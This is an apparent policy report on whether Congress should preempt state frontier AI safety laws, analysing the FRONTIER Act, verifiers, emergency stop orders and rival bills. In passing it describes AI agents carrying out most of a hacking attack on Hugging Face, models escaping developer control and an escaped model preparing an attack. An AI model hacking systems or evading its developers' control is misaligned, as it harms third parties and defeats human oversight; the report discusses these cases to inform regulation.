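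Some laws would apply with or without the bar. The thieves have committed federal crimes, and the FBI can investigate if the company reports the theft. If the company's shares trade publicly, it may have to tell investors. It might also have to report to the federal cybersecurity agency, if the agency's long-delayed rule is in force by then and covers AI developers. State data breach laws would survive the bar, but they cover people's personal information, not model weights. The patient's family could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to overcome the argument that the gang, not the developer, caused the death.

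Hospitals would get no warning in March under either arrangement, so in this case the state laws help mainly by making the developer commit to some level of security beforehand. A federal law requiring a report as soon as the weights were stolen would protect the hospitals better than the three state laws do.

### What an exemption for ordinary law would save

The moratorium's supporters added an exception for "generally applicable" laws, and most later proposals include one. The exception would preserve much of state law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Those laws apply to every kind of business, so the suits could probably go ahead under a bar with this exception.

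SB 53 clearly singles out AI, so the exception would not protect it. In less clear cases, LawAI finds little agreement among experts and no court decisions that help much. Its example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans copying a performer's voice without permission by any technological means. The act covers more than AI, but Tennessee passed it because of AI.

Colorado's new law is another hard case. It regulates technology that uses personal data to help make decisions about people, without using the words "artificial intelligence". The 2025 moratorium could still have blocked the law, even though that wording might make it look generally applicable, because the moratorium would also have covered "automated decision systems".

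The uncertainty extends to lawsuits over rogue AI agents. California's ordinary hacking and unfair competition laws would probably survive a bar. But the bar might override the state's rule that a company can't escape liability by blaming an AI system for acting autonomously, because that rule is specifically about AI. OpenAI could then try to use that defence in the suits over Hugging Face. The same problem would arise if a state court treated frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability for such activities is an old, general doctrine, but a developer could argue that applying it to frontier AI creates a special rule for AI.

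Whether injured people could still sue would depend largely on whether Congress barred state "laws" or state "requirements". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state boat-safety laws and regulations did not prevent an ordinary injury suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did prevent one, because awarding damages in effect requires a safer device. The moratorium referred to a "law or regulation", which favours victims, but a later draft could change that phrase without attracting much notice.

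A developer can benefit from these arguments even if it doesn't win them. A state attorney general with a small budget may hesitate to bring a case that begins with two years of litigation over preemption. In a June 2026 letter about a House draft with a three-year freeze, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

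### Can Congress bar state laws without regulating anyone?

The constitutional objection to barring state AI laws without adding federal rules comes from *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal statute had prohibited states from authorizing sports betting, but Congress had not made such betting a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to legalize it, and the Supreme Court struck down the prohibition because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court said a federal statute can preempt state law only if it is best read as regulating private parties. It also said that each state was free to set its own policy on sports betting if Congress chose not to regulate it directly.

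Barring state AI laws without adding federal safety rules looks vulnerable to this reasoning. The moratorium was an instruction to states and required nothing of developers.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent on the other side. It too is addressed to states, barring them from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services. But the Court in *Murphy* treated it as valid preemption because it in effect gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares, subject only to federal limits. By the same reasoning, Congress could give developers a federal right to build and sell AI free of state AI rules. The betting statute in New Jersey's case was different because it gave private parties no rights.

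An opponent could reply that airlines remained subject to extensive federal safety rules after 1978, whereas a frontier developer would have a federal right with hardly any federal limits. This is a strong policy argument, but it would probably fail as a constitutional one because the Court did not say how many limits there must be. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk further by writing the bar as a right of developers instead of a command to states. It could also make the bar a condition of federal grants, as the Senate tried to do, because a state can refuse a grant. Courts would then ask whether the amount at stake was so large that the state had no real choice.

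The airline law is less helpful to supporters of a moratorium as a model of good policy. LawAI notes that the law displaced state law on three well-understood subjects after decades of experience, and that Congress had already decided that competition should govern fares. States kept their laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The AI moratorium covered almost the whole subject of AI, and most of its supporters said that Congress would write the rules later.

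### What happened to employee health plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) shows what can happen when preemption goes further than the federal rules that accompany it. Congress mainly wanted to protect pensions and wrote detailed requirements for them. The act also covered employers' health plans, but it set almost no rules on what they must pay for. Even so, it preempted state laws that "relate to" either kind of plan.

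Earlier versions of the bill would have preempted state law only on subjects that it regulated. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate versions broadened the preemption clause shortly before passage. States could still regulate insurance companies, but an employer that paid its workers' medical claims itself was largely free of state rules on benefits. For many years there were few federal rules on benefits either.

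John McGann, who worked for a music company in Texas, learned in 1987 that he had AIDS. After he told his employer, the company began paying health claims itself and cut its health plan's lifetime limit for AIDS from $1 million to $5,000. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that ERISA allowed this. Congress did not generally ban lifetime limits in such plans until the Affordable Care Act of 2010, 36 years after ERISA.

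Congress acted sooner on some narrower problems. In the 1980s and 1990s it let people keep their health coverage for a time after losing a job and required health plans to cover a minimum hospital stay after childbirth. But employers and insurers had grown used to their own legal protection and defended it. In 2001 the House and Senate passed different bills to make it easier for patients to sue their health plans, but neither became law. In 2004 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote of a "regulatory vacuum" and urged Congress and her own Court to revisit the subject.

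ERISA went further than an AI bar that exempted ordinary law, because it also blocked many ordinary lawsuits. But it was milder in that it imposed some federal duties on the people who ran health plans. The main difference is probably in who gets hurt and when. Health plans harmed a steady stream of identifiable people who could tell Congress about it, and progress was still slow. A gap in the law on catastrophic AI risk might harm no one until a catastrophe harmed a great many people.

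### Would a bar bring federal rules sooner?

Supporters of a bar can argue that it would give Congress time and a reason to act, because without state laws voters would blame Congress for any accident. LawAI accepts part of this argument. It says that if states could not respond while the risks grew, pressure might build for much heavier federal regulation than the industry would otherwise have faced.

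The history of electricity regulation offers some support for the idea that Congress would eventually fill the gap. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate wholesale sales of electricity across state lines, which left nobody regulating them. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935, but only after eight years, and amid the Depression and public anger at the electricity companies. AI has changed a great deal in the eight years to December 2026. At the start of that period, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few passable paragraphs.

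The argument against barring state AI laws without adding safety rules is that it would give AI companies what they want without requiring anything in return. The companies want relief from state laws, and supporters of safety rules want federal duties, so the two sides could otherwise trade. LawAI concludes that giving the companies this relief up front would weaken Congress's incentive to make a deal. It would also prevent Congress from learning which state rules work. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, closely resembles one California had already enacted. Even a bad state law can be useful, since complaints about Colorado's original act created much of the support for a federal standard.

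The bargaining argument seems stronger to me than the claim about pressure, though neither has been tested on AI.

A time limit on the ban might preserve some incentive for companies to bargain, because they would know that states could regulate again when it expired. Dean Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional would freeze four kinds of state AI law for three years but make its federal disclosure duties permanent. LawAI suggests two years. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to even a short freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reported.

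Temporary bars can also last longer than planned. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The extensions may well have been good policy, but they show that Congress could also extend a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

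### What different state laws cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, assumes that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive as a result, so they and their workers would pay more tax.

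The result depends heavily on those assumptions, which are the association's own. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, the extra tax revenue might be nearer $280 billion. If state laws hardly affect adoption, most of the $600 billion would disappear. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few of those dealt with catastrophic risk.

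A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system may worry about differing state rules on medical decisions, but it has little reason to care whether California requires the system's developer to publish a safety framework. Congress therefore can't use the estimate to determine what it would gain by overriding SB 53. To judge whether preemption was worthwhile, Congress would also have to subtract from any gain the expected cost of any harm the state laws would have prevented.

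The underlying complaint is still reasonable. Matt Schruers, the association's president, told the December panel that some online safety laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the information they would need to do it. That conflict is a real problem for a small company subject to both kinds of law. LawAI acknowledges that rules written too early can also lock an industry into poor practices, though it says the state AI laws in effect when it wrote did not significantly burden developers. Congress could fix the conflict over age checks by preempting state laws on that subject, without changing the rules on stolen model weights.

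### The duties Europe would still impose

The EU's AI Act (2024) would still apply to American companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, because Congress cannot preempt European law. The Act is stricter than any of the three state laws. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

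The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, a power that no American state law on frontier models provides.

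The duties in the EU's AI Act would still protect Americans to some extent, because when a company tests a model and secures its weights to comply with European law, that work usually protects people elsewhere too. A developer might also keep its American safety framework because the EU requires one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

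The EU's AI Act protects Americans only partly. A developer can avoid its duties by not offering a model in Europe, and the act may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, such as the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model from Europe, the company can still sell it in the United States. The EU can also relax its rules without consulting Americans.

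In the example of the stolen weights, a developer that followed the European code would have to report the theft to the Commission within five days of learning about it, long before any of the three states required a report. That report might be the only mandatory warning anyone received in March. The code does not require the Commission to share it with the US government or American hospitals.

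## Would the bills that pair preemption with safety rules close the gap?

The leading bill would close much of the gap for the biggest developers, but it could first widen it for a year or more. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a broad draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. In July they introduced a reworked version of its rules for frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in force.

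### The June draft

The June text was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its 269 pages also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft's main frontier duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm DLA Piper thought these duties drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws.

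In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over anything that happens at or after a model's deployment.

"Development" is hard to separate from deployment because many safety duties involve both. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the day of release. California could call this a deployment rule, and a developer could answer that the report mostly describes tests it ran during development. "Specifically" is also hard to apply, because it requires deciding when a law is really about AI.

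People who had studied the draft disagreed about which state laws it would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override Illinois's SB 315. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office said it would federalize the frontier safety laws of all three states. Her office also expected it to displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

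A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill narrows the subjects on which states would lose power but also drops the three-year limit.

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act puts developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months, not one year.

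| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; send the Commerce Department regular summaries of risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
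| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The incident rule clearly improves on the state laws because it covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. In the earlier example, hackers stole a model in March and a hospital patient died in June. Once the federal reporting system was running, the developer would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of learning about the theft. State attorneys general who had signed up would also receive the report. Nobody would have to warn the hospitals, but officials would have three months in which they could.

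Loss of control also counts even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and in late May OpenAI might have argued that agents on an unapproved message board had not yet escaped its control.

The fines are much larger than California's because each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. After 301 days, a company that promised a $300 million safeguard and never installed it could owe more than the safeguard would have cost. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up, including Ohio's. But a federal suit would block or pause state suits over the same violations, so a weak federal case could hold up a stronger state one.

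A large developer's framework must cover nine subjects, and Commerce must issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks. These regulations could address the vague frameworks that Bullock criticizes. Rep. Lori Trahan's office treats them as binding on developers in its summary of the bill. Yet section 4, which contains the duty to write a framework and the fine for breaching that duty, does not mention the regulations. A developer with a thin framework could therefore argue that it had complied with section 4 and owed no fine.

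### The developer with $2 billion and few customers

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI in three years, trained a frontier model and earned $40 million would have spent twice the required amount but fallen $10 million short on revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a verifier.

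The state laws set their threshold by revenue alone, at $500 million in the previous year. The table compares four frontier developers under both systems, assuming each earns its revenue evenly over the three years.

| Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $2 billion | Not large | Not large |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
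| $1.8 billion | $750 million | Large | Not large |
| $6 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |

The bill would therefore cover some heavily funded laboratories that the states miss. But if it displaced the state laws, the company in the third row would no longer need the framework those laws now require. Such companies may become more common as training gets cheaper.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good reason to spare a small start-up, but not a laboratory that has spent $2 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use may earn nothing from it.

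Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act's test would make it cover the laboratory in the example. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an either-or test from Anthropic's policy framework, which would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual research spending on AI exceeded $1 billion. That test would still miss the example if the laboratory spread its $2 billion evenly, at about $667 million a year.

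The revenue and spending of affiliates count towards the totals. But the bill defines an affiliate only as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by another in that way, or shares a controlling owner with it. Read literally, this definition leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably reject that reading because the result is so odd, but the sponsors could easily remove the doubt.

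Commerce can raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same ability from a third of the computing. After two years, a model that now needs slightly more than 10^26 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^25, and the bill would not apply to it. Under the bill, Commerce must set the thresholds to include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but in this case it would lack the power to do so.

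A one-way rule makes some sense because it stops an agency from extending its own authority to thousands of companies that Congress never meant to regulate. But Congress could get much of the same protection by setting a limit that Commerce could not go below.

### Independent verification

The bill's most ambitious proposal is to have independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, judge very large developers' safeguards. Auditors under the Illinois law check whether a company has kept its promises, but these organizations would also judge whether the promises were good enough, using the bill's test that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

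Suppose a verifier finds that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that its filters are too weak.

1. The verifier sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, with the corrections it recommends. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about an ordinary report.
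3. The verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer must pass this opinion on to Commerce and publish a redacted copy of the original report.
4. If the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

These steps do not expressly require the developer to make the corrections. A company could answer that it intended to do nothing and still comply with the section, as long as the verifier did not think the risk imminent. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might add such a requirement. But the phrase appears among the licensing rules for verifiers, so it may refer only to corrections by the verifiers themselves.

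Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies fix such problems early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects more broadly to letting the developer decide first whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it.

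Fathom supports verifiers on the grounds that AI changes too fast for Congress to write testing methods into a statute. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and Commerce could remove those that proved unreliable. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete to please their clients. The bill tries to prevent this among verifiers by giving them a reason to report problems. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to act.

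The developer still chooses its verifier, though, and a failure that would make a verifier lose its licence may take years to appear. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that a verifier causes through willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier knowingly approved bad safeguards and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue it.

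Some immunity is probably necessary. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could lead to a trillion-dollar claim, and a small firm could not pay such a claim. The case for immunity seems weaker when a verifier lies about a risk to property. The bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in their reports, but the fines in that section of the bill apply only to developers.

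### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In the Fable 5 case, Lutnick had to rely on export law, which has little to do with Americans' use of a model. An emergency order under the bill could stop Americans from using a model too, and could cover one that a company used only internally, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

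The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for notice, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but each renewal requires a new finding. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

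Under the bill, an order must state its basis and what would end it, and the Secretary must publish final orders with reasons. Anthropic got much less than this in June. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A company could lose a model for 45 days and, if the order then lapsed, never get a ruling on whether the government had enough evidence. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a shutdown of the same length under the bill could end without ordinary court review.

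The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", is less strict than it sounds. Because a catastrophic risk is only the possibility of a disaster, it may be present as soon as a developer has a model that could foreseeably cause one. On that reading, the Secretary could stop the model in the biological weapon example on the day of its first test, even if no one was planning an attack. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean that the harm itself is close. The bill doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the extent of the Secretary's power is unclear.

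The ambiguity also affects what the rest of the government may do, because the emergency order would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

This would prevent some repeats of the Fable 5 letter, though perhaps not all. The rule applies to actions that rest wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official could cite foreign espionage or trade policy instead. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a provision about foreign military intelligence. A court would have to decide what the government's real reason was.

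The rule could also get in the way during an emergency. Suppose FBI agents have a warrant to seize servers on which an escaped model is preparing an attack. Because the seizure would restrict the model largely because of imminent danger, the developer could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce may order it. The Secretary could issue an order within the hour, but the FBI would then depend on one official being available and agreeing. An exception for ordinary law enforcement would remove that risk without letting other agencies license models.

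An emergency order can't do much about weights that are already public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. That group would not normally include a stranger who had downloaded the model.

### When the bar starts and the duties do not

The bar on state rules has no start date, so it would normally take effect on the day the bill becomes law. Several of the federal duties would begin later. The table assumes that the July text becomes law on 1 March 2027 and that Commerce meets its deadlines and licenses a verifier on the day its regulations are due.

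| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Bar on state duties; public reports on new models; emergency orders |
| 28 August 2027 | Commerce's regulations and its system for incident reports |
| 1 March 2028 | Frameworks, annual audits and registration for large developers |
| 28 August 2028 | Very large developers must have hired a verifier |
| 28 February 2029 | First report from a verifier hired on the last possible day |

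If the bar on state laws displaced SB 53, Californian developers would have no legal duty, state or federal, to publish or follow a framework for a year. For up to six months, they might also have nowhere to send an incident report. If hackers stole a model's weights in the last week of March 2027, the Commerce Department might not hear about it until autumn, if at all.

The wait for verifiers could be much longer than the table suggests. A very large developer wouldn't need one until a year after Commerce first licenses an organization with room for another client. If no organization qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market to take years to develop, while the preemption would be immediate and permanent.

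Companies need time to write a framework that meets new rules, which is a reason to delay the federal duty. The state duty need not end before the federal one starts, because large developers already have frameworks that comply with SB 53 and could keep following them.

Permanent preemption is also legally risky because the federal rules replacing state laws might not survive review in court. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls displacing named state laws under those conditions "a bold bet". The July text has no clause that would restore state authority if a court struck down the federal duties, so the preemption might stay in force without them.

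### What counts as a new obligation?

The July text might not displace the existing state laws at all. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risk.

"New" might mean created after the federal law passes. The California, New York and Illinois laws already exist, so they would survive and only later laws would be at risk. It might instead mean additional to what federal law requires, in which case every state duty in the three areas could be preempted, whatever its date.

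The text leaves unclear whether the ban covers existing state laws. A state could argue that Congress would have left out "new" if it had wanted to remove them. A developer could argue that banning enforcement as well as adoption makes more sense if the ban covers laws already in force. The sponsors' summary supports the developer, since it describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws. But members of Congress vote on the text, and some judges give little weight to a summary.

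The clause may also cover more than catastrophic risk. The part on incident reports refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a serious failure of a safety measure. It does not require the incident to be catastrophic or the model to be a frontier model, although its heading contains the word "frontier". If a state required the maker of a small diagnostic model to report failures that endangered patients, the maker could argue that the clause blocked the state's rule, even though the federal duties would not apply to it because its model was far below 10^26 operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of this kind of spillover into laws that protect patients and consumers.

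States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive, because the three areas cover reports by developers, not by their employees. Section 9 does not mention a state's power to block a dangerous model or make its developer pay for harm, but a developer could argue that a state's stop order conflicted with the federal emergency system.

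### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision uses floor preemption, so stronger state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

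Floor preemption would remove the biggest objection to the July text, because states could keep stronger rules. It would also make the meaning of "new" matter less. But someone would have to compare laws that are stronger in some respects and weaker in others. For example, California's SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on incident reports, allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours, but stronger in that it requires a framework from the company with $1.8 billion in revenue and $750 million in AI spending, which the July bill does not.

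A court could compare the laws clause by clause. California would then lose its 15-day deadline but keep its framework rule for that company, and developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal law. Or a court could compare each law as a whole, and one judgment about overall strength would determine whether all of the state law's duties are preempted or none are. Comparing clause by clause seems better for safety, but it gives companies more to argue about.

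A floor might not solve the timing problem either. No federal duties would be in force during the first year, so a state framework rule would be stronger than current federal law, but it might be weaker than the duties due to begin the following March. The gap would close if the text compared state law with the federal duties already in force.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the July bill argue that developers should answer to one set of rules. Obernolte said the Act would "provide developers with clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. A company usually sells the same model in Texas as in New York, so fifty different safety audits would mostly repeat each other. A federal office could also compare incidents across companies and combine them with classified test results, which a state office normally couldn't see.

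The bill would protect people in the 47 states that have no frontier law, and it does more than the state laws on incident reports, verification and fines. Some sceptics have accepted preemption in exchange. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, criticized the preemption clause in the June draft. The sponsors then narrowed the clause over seven weeks of consultation. Public Knowledge later supported the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases.

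Uniformity is most needed where state rules conflict, and the three frontier laws hardly conflict. The need could become serious if twenty states each required a separate audit with different methods. Floor preemption would not prevent that, which is why Broadband Breakfast asks whether the industry would accept a floor or see it as the same patchwork. Congress could let one federal audit satisfy every state's audit rule, which would remove most of the duplication while leaving states free to regulate subjects the federal law does not cover.

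For the biggest developers, the July bill would be a better permanent system than the three state laws. Its worst faults are the missing start date and the word "new", and neither seems necessary to a national standard.

### The other proposals

Several other federal proposals would do parts of the same work. The table sets them beside the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Job | FRONTIER Act | Other proposals |
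|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and mitigate risk | Large developers write a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic's draft: tests and safety plans |
| 2. Disclose | Public frameworks and reports on new models | Anthropic's draft: public safety plans and reports on new models. Risk Evaluation Act: code, data and weights to the Energy Department on request |
| 3. Report incidents | Reports to Commerce within 72 hours; no protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic's draft: reports to Commerce and whistleblower protection. AI Whistleblower Protection Act: protection for staff |
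| 4. Outside checks | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the biggest companies | Anthropic's draft: registered evaluators. Risk Evaluation Act: government tests |
| 5. Power to stop a model | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Anthropic's draft: court order. Risk Evaluation Act: no release without taking part in testing. AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown of AI systems |
| 6. Liability | No new right for victims to sue; verifiers largely immune | The Senate draft with a duty of care, and the CLAIM Act |

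Anthropic's draft, which the company shared privately with members of Congress, resembles the FRONTIER Act in its safety plans, incident reports and preemption of state rules. The main difference is who could stop a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency would have the power to act, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft would also cover fewer dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control.

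Anthropic has just lost two models to a government order, so it has an interest in making such orders harder to get, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. Evidence about a model can also be highly technical, and a judge may need more time to assess it than the public can safely wait. However, judges can grant temporary orders within hours, and a judge could have asked for the evidence of a cyber weapon, which the government has never published. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act faster but bars ordinary court review for up to 45 days. A provisional order lasting a few days, followed by a judge's decision, would combine that speed with early court review.

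Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter system in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Energy Department that every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join. A developer that released a model without complying would face steep daily fines. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon, and draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

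The Risk Evaluation Act relies much less on companies' own judgment than the FRONTIER Act. But it seems to require developers only to take part in the tests before release, not to pass them, so a model with alarming results might still reach the public. It could also require developers to hand over their models' weights, and each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal them. Against that, the Energy Department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of guarding secrets. The department could propose raising or lowering the computing threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change. This is slower than letting an agency decide, though still better than a threshold that can only rise.

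Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting AI systems down, which helps only when someone knows which system to shut down. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a kill switch would not have helped during that time. It could still limit the damage once the company knew, and a shutdown rule would work better alongside a rule on monitoring and reporting.

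The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report serious AI dangers to the government or to their managers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Obernolte and Lieu sponsored the House version. Oddly, Obernolte's own FRONTIER Act has no such protection. The June draft did, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the protection the best-designed part of that draft. Under the July text, an engineer could use the new federal channel to report that her company had lost control of a model, but the Act would not stop the company from firing her.

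The Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to officials and managers, not leaks to competitors, and the danger reported must be substantial and specific. These limits answer an objection employers could raise, that the bill would encourage staff to disclose trade secrets over ordinary disagreements about risk. General whistleblower laws are a poor substitute while so little of what a frontier developer does with a dangerous model is illegal. The bill would not by itself require a company to fix anything, but it could easily be added to the FRONTIER Act.

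In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of another measure, the SAFE AI Act. The outline has no operative wording, which matters because the FRONTIER Act's effect on three state laws may depend on the word "new". The sponsors can reasonably reply that such wording is easier to settle before a bill exists than after companies and states have taken sides over it.

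## Why has Congress not passed a law?

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law mainly because supporters could not agree on what to do about state laws, and because the Republican leaders who ran both chambers in 2025 and 2026 were in no hurry to hold a vote. No frontier safety bill appears to have got far enough to face the Senate's 60-vote threshold or a presidential veto, which are also serious obstacles. Both will matter more from January, when Democrats take control of Congress while President Trump remains in office.

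Democrats did not pass a law when they controlled the Senate either. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with technology executives and others. The resulting report, published in May 2024, recommended at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Several bipartisan AI bills stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, but Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy also contributed, because the public never learned why the bills were needed. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a draft for comment and their bill hasn't advanced either.

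### The case for waiting

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The best argument for his view is that the science is unsettled. For example, researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, so a law requiring a particular test might commit developers to a bad one.

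In answer, Representative Trahan would begin with reporting and audits, which would show Congress what it is dealing with. She told Hendrix that the June draft's three-year limit on preemption would also force Congress to revisit the law, which it never seriously did with Section 230, the law that shields internet services. Her argument is weaker for the July bill, which dropped the time limit.

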